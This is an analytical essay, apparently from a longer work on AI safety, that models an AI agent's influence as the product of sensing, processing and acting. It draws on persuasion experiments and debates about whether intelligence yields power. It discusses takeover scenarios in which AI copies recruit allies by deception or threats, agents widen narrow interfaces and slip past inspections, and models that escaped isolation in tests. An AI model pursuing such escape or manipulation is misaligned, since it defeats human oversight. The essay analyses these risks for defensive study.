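| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 draft replies (Llama models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal details about the listener | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of one written message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |

In every conversation the model could read what the listener wrote, so the personal details added to information it already had. Their small effect therefore does not show that input matters little. The comparison with a written message removes the listener's replies, but it also reduces the output to a single text of 200 words, and either change could explain the difference.

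The effects of some changes depended on the model. The newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gained more from the instruction to use facts than the older GPT-4o did. The instruction raised the number of checkable claims the newer GPT-4o made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Choosing among drafts helped the most advanced models by only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were more alike.

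The researchers also combined the choice among drafts with fine-tuning, or further training, on persuasive conversations. They found no significant interaction between the two. But fine-tuning alone added only 0.3 points, which is too small an effect to tell whether the two effects multiply or add.

Companies also train their models differently, and a model's size does not capture those differences. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 participants and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

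### Limiting a persuader's output

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), changed output much more directly. It compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved listeners by 8.3 points and the AI by about 14. After two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, the debaters who returned moved listeners by 9.7 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

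The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers then limited the same kind of AI to replies averaging 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds. Its effect dropped by 4.2 points, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

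This is a good test of output because the models and the number of turns stayed the same. Cutting the words in each reply by 81% reduced persuasion by only about 30%. In a weighted product, that would imply a weight of about 0.2 for the number of words, or about 0.3 for the number of claims, so the plain product, with a weight of 1, does not fit. Since the researchers changed length and speed together, we cannot tell which mattered more.

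In a test with £1 bonuses that listeners could give to Save the Children, the AI also outperformed professional canvassers, raising donations by 21 pence per person compared with their 7. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could detect no effect on a new donation.

### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

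All these listeners had agreed to a conversation, but outside such experiments a persuader first has to reach people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates receiving a message from accepting it.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both steps with 3,160 American voters who used a specially built chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. A second group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a payment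 of $1,500 a month, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the first is uncertain, with a range from −1.6 to 3.7.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. When it raised the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

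Rarity explains only part of the gap. The instruction raised the share of people who met at least one covert argument by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved as far as people in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations, about five times what Velez and colleagues found. The effect was therefore smaller by a factor of about two because the covert arguments reached only half the people, and by a further factor of about five because they persuaded those people less.

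Multiplying the number of people reached by the effect on each gives the total effect, just as multiplying the chances of success at successive steps gives the chance of completing them all. But sending each person more messages does not necessarily increase the effect in proportion. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for covert arguments encountered more than twice as many as those whose conversations offered the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further.

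The open and covert conditions differed in more than output. The open conversation was longer and more direct, and the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas some covert arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. Among users who had a suitable opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those the chatbot reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the open effect, but users were not randomly assigned to this group. A more forceful covert chatbot might persuade better but also put off more users. Even the restrained version seemed slightly more biased to its users than the ordinary one, and they were less willing to keep using it.

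### How to test for multiplication

Several of these studies changed two things together, but none varied input, processing and output separately and tested whether the effects multiply. Luo and colleagues crossed models with tools, but the tools did part of the processing. AISI crossed models with budgets, but model quality and budget both belong mainly to processing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied the model and the personal details in the same experiments, but the main analysis of personal details averaged their effect over many models.

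Such a test needs combinations. Suppose all three capacities start at 1, and the experimenter raises one, two or all three of them to 4. With equal weights, the formulas predict these levels of influence:

| Formula | One raised | Two raised | All three raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Weighted product | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| CES, *σ* = 0.5 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
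| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Changing one capacity at a time gives only the first column of the table, which may not distinguish an average from a weighted product because nobody knows the weights in advance. A product with half its weight on one factor predicts 2 when that factor rises to 4, as the average does. If the same is true of a second factor, the product predicts 2 × 2 = 4 when both rise to 4, while the average predicts 3.

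In a simulated warehouse, the experimenter could vary how many camera pictures the planner receives an hour, how many tokens it may use to reason before each decision, and how many moves the arms can make an hour, while keeping the model, its instructions and the incoming orders the same. Testing two levels of each capacity would require eight combinations. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) used a design of this size to test three tools for an agent that translates mathematics into a form a computer can check.

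All eight combinations are worth testing. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components with eight combinations instead of sixteen, and could still separate the effect of each component from the effects of pairs. But that design mixes the effects of different pairs together, and a test of whether capacities multiply depends mainly on the effects of pairs.

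Detecting an interaction also takes many runs. With two capacities at two levels each, the margin of error for the difference between the two gains is twice the margin for their average. Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect therefore takes four times as many runs as detecting the main effect, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many. Giving every combination the same simulated orders would remove some of the noise.

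The score should be a count, such as the number of orders filled in an hour minus the number staff would fill with the system switched off. A success rate would work poorly because it cannot exceed 100%, and that ceiling would make the capacities look like substitutes. If the weighted product is right, doubling the arms' speed should raise the score by the same percentage whatever the camera rate and reasoning budget. If the average is right, doubling the speed should add the same number of orders each time. If the minimum is right, it should add none unless the arms were the bottleneck.

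Further runs with a third level of each capacity would show whether the gains level off. Runs with the cameras off, or with no reasoning, would test what happens when a capacity is at or near zero. The experimenter would also have to repeat the whole experiment on different kinds of work, since Luo and colleagues found substitutes and complements in the same set of failures.

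## Influence that depends on other people's cooperation

A simulated warehouse can show how cameras, planning and robot arms combine, but a real warehouse also has staff, who can ignore the planner's instructions. Most large effects in human societies depend on other people's cooperation. A general needs soldiers who obey, a company needs customers who buy, and a new law does little if officials and the public disregard it. This is a serious objection to explaining an agent's influence by what it can sense, compute and do, because other people decide whether to cooperate.

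### Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, begins with a problem of definition. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, then the most powerful politicians are the most intelligent people alive, and Stalin was the most intelligent person ever. Hardly anybody uses the word like that. Patel therefore turns to a narrower meaning, skill at manipulating abstract concepts, and argues in three steps:

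1. The most powerful people are not the best at abstract reasoning. Patel suspects that extreme power may be even less correlated with this skill than with height.
2. Power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and the government gives the president authority. Games such as Go and Diplomacy give us the wrong intuitions, because they reward strategic reasoning in isolation.
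3. Intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals but strongly correlated with how well nations do. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like Trevithick.

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI system to outthink everyone. Patel accepts that a digital mind could seek power and have a politician's skills and drives, and claims only that training a system to be good at tasks such as coding does not bring it much closer to power.

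### How intelligent powerful people are

*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, partly tests the claim about height. Like Barak and Edelman's work, it uses the Swedish army's tests. The data cover 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. Army psychologists had also rated each man's noncognitive ability, which includes emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. This rating was the best predictor of who became a chief executive, followed by cognitive ability and then height. Patel's guess therefore looks wrong for business leaders, though heads of government may differ.

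The same data support Patel's broader point that ability is not enough. When Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5%. But more than a hundred times as many managers had a better combination and never got such a job in those seven years. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2016) found that Swedish municipal politicians are on average significantly smarter than the population, and a later version of the study found that this remains true after allowing for family background.

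Intelligence can be a real cause of power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Suppose the correlation between the two is 0.3, so that each extra standard deviation of intelligence goes with 0.3 standard deviations more power. Somebody more powerful than all but one person in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in power. On average, such people would be only 0.3 × 4.75 = 1.4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, roughly in the top 8%. In *AI 169 New Knowledge*, Mowshowitz argues, without using numbers, that within the human range other factors matter more for gaining power than being at the very top in intelligence. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site asks whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president.

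Other readers object that people differ too little in intelligence for such comparisons to reveal much about a far more intelligent system. One suggests comparing people with lions instead. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* calls the range from "village idiot to supergenius" a narrow band of all possible intelligence. Critics answer that no single scale of intelligence exists. The blog calls this a quibble, like refusing to say that a machine is larger than a person because "largeness" is ill-defined.

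If the correlation of 0.3 held far beyond the human range, we would expect a mind 10 standard deviations above average in intelligence to be only 3 standard deviations above average in power. That is more power than nearly everybody has, but much less than a head of government has. We have no good reason to trust this extrapolation, because such a mind might gain authority in ways that no person could. The narrow range of human intelligence therefore weakens Patel's evidence, but it doesn't show that such a mind would succeed in gaining authority.

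### Many copies working together

Patel's contrast between one AI system and many competing firms becomes less clear if a system can copy itself. As one reader points out, a single system that runs many copies and shares memories among them is already a collective. Patel's earlier essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, describes such collectives. An automated company could copy its best engineers or a whole successful team, put copies of its chief executive in charge of every product, and then merge what all the copies learned. Patel was only 25% sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

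If the AI copies shared the company's goals, the company would no longer need to persuade or pay employees to pursue those goals. It would still need customers and suppliers, and Patel expects profits and losses to remain a check on its internal plans. But its owners would find it harder to supervise AI managers who know far more about the company than they do.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity if enough of them coordinated against us. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age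 population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers.

This number depends heavily on the size of the training run. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If each copy uses as much computation as Karnofsky assumes, 10²⁶ operations would run only about 32,000 copies for a year. An AI company can run more copies, because one training run uses only part of its computing power, but running hundreds of millions requires far more hardware.

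A large population of copies would still need some human help at first, since people could switch off its servers. Karnofsky suggests that the copies could use payment, promises, threats or deception to recruit allies, who could then rent servers and property for them. For physical work, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark imagines a rogue AI system that pays people to wear special gloves so that it can give them feedback as they work.

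Recruiting a few allies is much easier than winning the trust of a nation. If only one person in a million would agree to help, there would still be about 8,000 willing people in the world. But a system that approached people at random would get about a million refusals for each ally, and anyone who refused could report it. The system would need a good way to find likely allies, which takes information and processing.

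### Authority that people hand over

People may also give AI systems authority because the systems are useful. Karnofsky expects companies to create huge numbers of them for profit and to let them take part in high-level decisions and operate robots and perhaps military drones. The systems would then gain most of their means of action without having to trick anybody.

Mowshowitz thinks competition will push organisations to put AI systems in charge instead of only taking their advice, and calls this "the Bismarck problem". A ruler with a genius as an adviser beats rulers without one, but loses to a rival who has put a genius in charge. The journalist Timothy Lee objects that a chief executive should be able to explain decisions, so people could check an AI system's advice before acting on it. Mowshowitz replies that some of the best decisions are hard to explain, so an organisation that insists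 on explanations will eventually lose to one that doesn't. Who is right depends on how often good decisions are hard to explain and how much time people have to check them.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that some of this transfer has already happened. They count an AI system as an actor in society when others treat its outputs as decisions, must arrange their behaviour around it and cannot easily bypass it. One of their examples is a bank that freezes a customer's account because a fraud-detection system flagged it. Replacing such a system becomes more disruptive as the organisation redesigns its procedures around it.

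A system that others depend on in this way has influence in the broad sense, because its outputs change what happens to people. It may still be unable to steer events towards goals of its own. The bank can adjust the fraud detector or overrule it in a particular case, at some cost.

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* describes granted authority as "keyholder" power, which a person gets from holding a bank code, for example, rather than from being clever. The essay treats intelligence as the ability to gain access that nobody intended to give. It argues that a far more intelligent system might do this on a huge scale, but that individuals have rarely, if ever, done anything so drastic, and that it may become harder as people lock up more of the world's resources. If people have already given a system access, it doesn't face this difficulty.

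### Power as a set of tasks

Shevlane and Dafoe (2021), in *The Machinery of Power*, explain how information processing contributes to power over people. They use the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, by which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. This is narrower than influence on the world, since it covers only behaviour. They describe four common ways to exercise it:

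- **Restrictions** make an action difficult or impossible, as when a messaging service blocks a link.
- **Incentives** reward or punish an action, as a speeding fine does.
- **Instructions** tell somebody what to do, as when an app sends a driver to a passenger.
- **Persuasion** leads somebody to choose an action voluntarily, as an advertisement may.

Each of these requires somebody or something to collect data about the person, process it to decide on a response, and carry out the response. These three tasks closely match input, processing and output. A speed camera, for example, bounces radio waves off a car, calculates its speed and compares it with the limit. If the car is too fast, the camera photographs it, software reads the number plate and finds the driver in a database, and the driver gets a fine by post.

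AI helps mainly with processing. It can interpret images, speech and text, identify people, judge their behaviour and predict how they will respond. Better processing can also make it worthwhile to collect more data. The United States took seven years to tabulate its 1880 census, but only two to tabulate the more complicated 1890 census, when it used punched-card machines. Similar machines allowed Britain to add questions about the number of children in each household to its 1911 census.

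Shevlane and Dafoe say that power takes "background power resources", such as money, reputation or legal authority, as well as the ability to perform these tasks well. A speed camera run by somebody with no right to issue fines would have little effect on drivers. When Shevlane and Dafoe discuss instructions, they assume that people will comply and don't explain why. The reasons matter, however. For example, the telegraph let governments direct distant diplomats and naval captains much more closely, but only because those people already had to obey them.

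For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to strengthen many existing forms of authority, and they warn that making AI more widely available does not necessarily distribute power more widely. They are mostly thinking of states and companies that use AI as a tool. An AI system acting for itself might perform all the tasks well, but it would first have to acquire the authority, money or reputation.

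### Mann's four sources of power

Recent work on how AI could concentrate power often starts from the sociologist Michael Mann, who divided social power into four sources. Ideological power is influence over what people believe and value, economic power is control of production and wealth, military power is organised force, and political power is the state's authority to make and enforce rules. The persuasion experiments measured a small part of ideological power, while Patel's example of the president mainly concerns political power.

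One source of influence can often be used to gain another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how companies can turn wealth into cultural influence by buying media outlets, and into political influence through lobbying and donations. Politicians may also favour economically powerful groups without direct pressure, because they want to keep the economy strong. But influence can't always be converted in this way, and a senior police official may have great political power and still be unable to become rich or famous.

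All four sources have traditionally required many people to cooperate. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can delay orders they think are wrong. If AI systems and robots did this work, whoever controlled them would need the consent of far fewer people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that a nation's economic power will depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Automation would then partly replace cooperation with something a government or company can buy, though the people who make the chips, supply the electricity and control access to the systems could still refuse to cooperate.

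### What happens when the warehouse staff stop cooperating

Suppose the warehouse's ten arms move 600 boxes an hour, and 20 staff who follow the planner's instructions move another 400. If the staff stop following the instructions, the effect on the planner's influence depends on how we model cooperation.

If we count cooperation as part of **output capacity**, the staff are like 20 extra arms that have stopped working. The total falls from 1,000 boxes an hour to 600, and seven more arms would make up the loss. This approach works well for labour that is easy to replace. It also works when the staff ignore only half the instructions, because they then resemble unreliable arms.

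If cooperation is a fourth factor, the product becomes *W* = *I* × *P* × *O* × *C*, where *C* is the share of the planner's instructions to staff that they follow. In the first hour after staff stop following instructions, the arms are still moving boxes, so the formula is wrong to give zero influence. But zero may be nearly right a day later if the staff have also stopped maintaining the arms. If each arm jams once every eight hours on average and only a person can clear it, about four of the ten will still be working after eight hours. After 24 hours, the arms' expected total output is only 30 boxes an hour.

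Treating cooperation as a fourth factor, alongside sensing, computing and acting, works best when everything depends on one permission. If the manager cancels the planner's access to the whole system, better cameras or more arms will not help.

Cooperation can also be a property of the environment. In LaValle and colleagues' notation, the staff are then part of *f*, the rule that turns the planner's actions into the next state of the warehouse. If the staff stop cooperating, the planner can send the same instructions as before, but they no longer change the part of the warehouse that depends on staff. Abel and colleagues show that an agent has no empowerment in an environment that ignores its actions, and their result applies to that part.

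This model must describe how the staff behave, including why they stopped cooperating. Perhaps they lost trust because the planner kept sending them to the wrong bays. Suppose the share of instructions they follow equals the share that have recently been right. If half the instructions are right, the staff follow half of all instructions, and only 25% are both right and followed. Raising the planner's accuracy to 90% increases this to 81%. Useful work more than triples, although accuracy less than doubles, because better processing also makes the staff more willing to cooperate. If they stopped because of low pay, better instructions would not restore their cooperation, but a planner with access to the company's bank account could offer them a bonus.

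Staff can also work against the planner. If they put 400 boxes an hour back where the arms found them, the net total falls to 200 an hour. Treating the staff as lost arms would still give an estimate of 600, and multiplying by a cooperation factor of zero would give an estimate of zero.

Treating cooperation as a property of the environment seems the most realistic choice for influence on a whole society, because people respond to what an agent does and what they think it wants. But it loses much of the original formula's simplicity. Two copies of the same planner, with the same cameras and arms, could have very different influence in two warehouses because one group of staff trusts it and the other doesn't.

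## Whether limiting one capacity keeps influence limited

Many safety proposals hold one factor close to zero and let the others grow. For example, a company that does not trust its warehouse planner could keep the software but let it control only one slow arm. This seems to keep influence limited, because anything times zero is zero.

But limiting one factor guarantees a small product only if that factor is zero. Suppose a company holds output capacity at 0.01 while input and processing capacity both grow from 1 to 1,000. The plain product rises from 0.01 to 10,000, and the weighted product with equal weights rises from about 0.2 to 22. Under the CES formula with an elasticity of 0.5, influence cannot exceed 0.03 however large the other two capacities become. If influence equals the smallest of the three capacities, it stays at 0.01. Limiting one capacity therefore reliably limits influence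 only if the others are poor substitutes for it.

### Removing one pillar of agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Affordances** are the actions available to a system for changing the world. Their example of somebody with none is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed.
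- **Goal-directedness** means preferring one outcome to another. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A language model trained only to predict human text has no such preference, but developers usually add goals in later training.
- **Intelligence** is knowledge together with the ability to learn, remember and reason.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that loss of control usually requires intelligence, goals and affordances (the means to act on the world), so removing any one would prevent most cases of it. The paper proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would have no goals and would only estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. Its affordances would also be minimal, because each question has one correct probability according to the system's model of the world, which leaves it nothing to choose. The proposal limits both goals and affordances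 because agency comes in degrees and either limit might fail.

Locked-in syndrome shows how hard it is to reduce affordances to zero. The journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had the condition, dictated a memoir by blinking one eye. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that even an AI system confined to a sealed-off computer has some affordances, because its operators read what it writes.

Goal-directedness does not correspond to input, processing or output. A system without goals can still change the world, for example when its forecast of an election result affects how people vote. To avoid such effects, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking Scientist AI about an imaginary world in which it does not exist. Removing a system's goals prevents it from steering events for its own purposes, but the system may still have a great deal of influence in the broader sense.

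A user can also supply what a system was built without. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, acting on the answers and reporting the results. The user then supplies both the goal and the affordances, so the two limits fail together. If each limit had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, both would fail only 1% of the time. Bengio and colleagues propose that another copy of the system screen questions and answers for danger, and they say that preventing misuse also takes laws and security measures.

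In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) uses a different set of three factors: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that combines all three, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He wants governments to prevent this combination and developers to build "Tool AI", which may be very strong in one or two of these factors but never all three. For example, a program can be far better than any person at chess and still be harmless, because it does nothing else.

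Intelligence is how well a system thinks and generality is how many fields it can think in, so both describe processing. Autonomy depends mostly on what people allow, such as how long the system may act before somebody has to approve. None of the three describes sensors or means of action, so a system with no outside connections could have Aguirre's full combination. A system that lacks part of the combination could still do serious damage, as in Jones's example of an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering.

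Aguirre expects people to combine AI tools into larger systems under human oversight. A limit would then have to apply to the whole combination, because several narrow tools may be general when combined. Bengio and colleagues add that narrow systems might collude.

Aguirre proposes limiting processing directly, through hard caps on the compute that developers may use to train and run AI systems. He considers these enforceable because only a few companies make the specialised chips. But a fixed cap becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient every year, the same cap allows about 100 times as much effective compute after five years, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

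*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) considers capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, but rejects any universal formula that multiplies such factors and denies that every catastrophe needs all five. A system with little autonomy can help somebody who wants to do harm, and one brief action can have lasting consequences. So a system can be safe in one respect and dangerous in another, and one can infer little from a low score on one factor without knowing who might make up for it. This does not contradict Bengio and colleagues, whose claim covers only loss of control and allows for exceptions.

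### Limiting access and permissions

A developer can also limit what a model can access without changing the model itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with such limits, because researchers still understand too little about how a model's own capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. The model's surroundings are easier to observe and change.

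They divide these surroundings into deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is what people use the system for and where. Permissions are what the system may do with its affordances. For example, an email account for the warehouse planner would be an affordance. A rule that the planner may email only warehouse staff, unless a manager approves, would be a permission.

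For each affordance, Stix and colleagues would first ask whether the task needs it. They would then consider every action the affordance makes possible, including harmful ones, and cut permissions to the minimum the task requires. Computer security experts call this the principle of least privilege. In high-stakes settings such as power grids, armed forces and AI research, they would also look for ways one system's failure could spread to others.

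The hardest part is considering every action the planner could take. Even an email account that reaches only warehouse staff gives the planner access to anything they can do and would agree to do, which could include ordering equipment, signing for deliveries and telephoning suppliers. Sienicki and Sienicki say more generally that restricting access works only if people can enforce the restriction, and that it also depends on which channels remain and whether other people or connected systems offer a way round it.

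*bounded ai might be viable* proposes limiting a system's capabilities along several dimensions, so that its impact stays bounded and people can interrupt it even if it is working against them. The system would lack abilities that become dangerous when combined with the ones it has. This is more realistic than relying on a single factor, but someone has to find the dangerous combinations. Twenty abilities form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and testing each ability separately would not cover any of these combinations.

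Stix and colleagues do not expect such limits to hold by themselves. They predict that economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give AI systems more affordances and permissions, including in high-stakes settings. They also warn that very advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. They think that without deliberate planning, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access and ability for a malfunction to cause loss of control.

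### Can an agent widen a narrow interface?

In *Interface-bound agents #2*, billjackson7 offers, as a hypothesis to explore, that an arbitrarily intelligent agent with a narrow interface will generally be able to widen it, then use the wider interface to widen it further, and so on. If so, most limits on the interface would be temporary. billjackson7 adds that some agents could have large effects without widening their interface, as in the example of the emailed virus design.

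billjackson7 lists four ways to widen an interface: better sensors, a better input channel, a better output channel and better actuators. Improving the channels means getting more out of the existing hardware through better processing, which can go only so far. A process of widening that continues indefinitely therefore needs new sensors or actuators. On billjackson7's definition these require a physical change, such as extra cameras or another robot, which the agent must make itself or persuade somebody else to make.

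However intelligent an agent is, it can take a first step toward widening its interface only if one exists. In LaValle and colleagues' notation, this means that some sequence of the agent's actions *u* leads, through the rule *f*, to a state in which it has more sensors or actuators. If a chess program can only display legal moves on a screen in an empty, locked room, no sequence of moves will get it a camera. This answers a question billjackson7 asks in the next post in the series, whether widening is ever impossible by definition. But if somebody is watching the screen, *f* includes that person, and nobody can list everything a person might do in response. Engineers therefore can't prove that a system people consult is unable to widen its interface, though they may be able to prove this for a closed machine.

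The most ordinary first step in widening is a good suggestion. Suppose the warehouse planner truthfully reports that two more cameras would halve its errors, and the manager buys them. billjackson7 counts this as widening, since an agent may persuade people by being useful to them. This requires no deception, and companies also give authority to AI systems because the systems are useful.

billjackson7 is more sceptical about a system that could take control of a person through conversation alone. A conversation carries at most a few hundred bits a second in each direction. The system would have to estimate the state of somebody's brain well enough to determine what that person does over minutes, hours or days, while other people and events keep changing it. The difficulty resembles that of the robot whose objects drift out of place faster than it can correct them. This is a good argument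 against anything like hypnosis, but a system that wants one more affordance only needs one person to agree to one request.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during internal security tests for which the company had reduced its safeguards, its models moved beyond the boundaries meant to isolate them. The first premise of the hypothesis is therefore true of some real systems under some conditions.

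The hypothesis also requires each step to make the next one easier, which is less certain. Suppose an interface starts at size 1 and the first widening adds 1. If each widening adds half as much as the one before, the interface never grows beyond 3, however long the process continues. If each adds 10% more than the one before, the interface reaches 58 after 20 widenings and keeps growing. Cameras in the warehouse probably follow the first pattern, because once two of them have halved the errors, the next two can remove only some of the remaining errors.

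An agent can use general resources such as money and internet access to get many other things, so gaining one of them is more likely to lead it to a useful next step than gaining another camera. Bengio and colleagues argue that limiting a system to acting over the internet is a much weaker restriction than it sounds, since the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

Finally, people may close an opening before the agent can use it. Suppose a system's interface doubles every week if nobody interferes, and at each inspection staff remove 90% of whatever it has added. With an inspection every four weeks, the interface grows to 16 times its starting size before staff cut it back to 2.5 times. With daily inspections, it grows by only about a third in four weeks, because staff remove most of each addition before the system can build on it. Staff would have to find and remove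 every addition to stop the growth completely.

Inspections also remove only what staff regard as a problem. Nobody will take out the cameras that the manager bought, because they save money. The third premise is therefore most likely to hold where widening is profitable, and in those cases the owner causes much of it. So the hypothesis is plausible for systems that work closely with people who benefit from them, but it is false for a closed machine that nobody consults, which makes the word "generally" too strong.

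### How fast the capacities could grow

If influence helps an agent improve its processing as well as its interface, all three capacities can grow together. Suppose they are equal, with a common value *x*, and each grows at *k* times the plain product:

d*x*/d*t* = *k* × *x* × *x* × *x* = *kx*³

Dividing by *x*³ and integrating from the starting value *x*₀ gives

1/*x*² = 1/*x*₀² − 2*kt*

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at time 1/(2*kx*₀²), when *x* becomes infinite. For example, if *x*₀ is 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year, each capacity starts out growing at 50% a year and becomes infinite after exactly one year. The first doubling takes nine months, the second about ten weeks and the third 17 days. Since nothing real becomes infinite, the equation must stop being accurate before then.

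This runaway comes from the plain product's increasing returns. The other formulas have constant returns, meaning that doubling every capacity only doubles influence. With equal capacities, all of them give

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, so *x* = *x*₀*e*^(*kt*)

This is ordinary exponential growth. From the same start, each capacity is 65% larger after one year and 148 times as large after ten.

The formulas with constant returns disagree once somebody limits a capacity. Suppose input and output stay at 1 and only processing grows. In the weighted product with equal weights, processing has an exponent of one third, so

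d*P*/d*t* = *kP*^(1/3), so *P* = (*P*₀^(2/3) + 2*kt*/3)^1.5

In the long run, processing grows as time to the power 1.5. Influence is the cube root of processing here, so it grows only as the square root of time. The table shows influence after ten years, again starting from 1 with *k* at 0.5 a year.

| Formula | All three grow | Only processing grows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product | infinite after one year | 148 |
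| Average | 148 | 5.3 |
| Weighted product | 148 | 2.1 |
| CES, *σ* = 0.5 | 148 | 1.4 |
| Minimum | 148 | 1 |

Holding the interface fixed greatly reduces influence under every formula, but it caps influence only under the minimum and the CES formula with an elasticity below 1. Under the weighted product, influence keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

Limiting one capacity helps least under the plain product. If people fix only output capacity, at *O*, the other two grow as d*x*/d*t* = *kOx*² and become infinite after 2/*O* years in this example. That is two years if *O* is 1 and 20 years if it is 0.1, so a stricter limit only postpones the runaway growth. Fixing output capacity has a more lasting effect under the weighted product, because the other two then grow as the cube of time instead of exponentially.

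### What delays and physical limits change

These equations assume that every gain takes effect at once. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI progress might lead to further AI progress in practice. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms and data that developers use to make better AI systems. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more chip factories. All three increase effective compute, and so processing capacity, but the production loop also requires a great deal of physical output.

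Forethought gives rough estimates for each loop by itself:

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵ times on Earth |

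Progress accelerates if doubling the inputs to a loop more than doubles its output. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If AI systems do all the research and the input is all the research done so far, then at 1.2 each doubling of output takes about 11% less time than the one before. The range includes both rapid acceleration and quick slowdown, since each doubling would take 39% less time than the one before at 3.6 and almost three times as long at 0.4.

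A delay rules out infinite growth in a finite time, because whatever the system gains during one cycle can't speed up progress until the next. But the delay may not postpone runaway growth for long. Suppose the gains in the plain-product example take effect only once every three months, when a new model finishes training. Each capacity is then 2.1 times its starting value after a year, instead of infinite, but it reaches 7.2 times after 18 months and about 20,000 times after two years.

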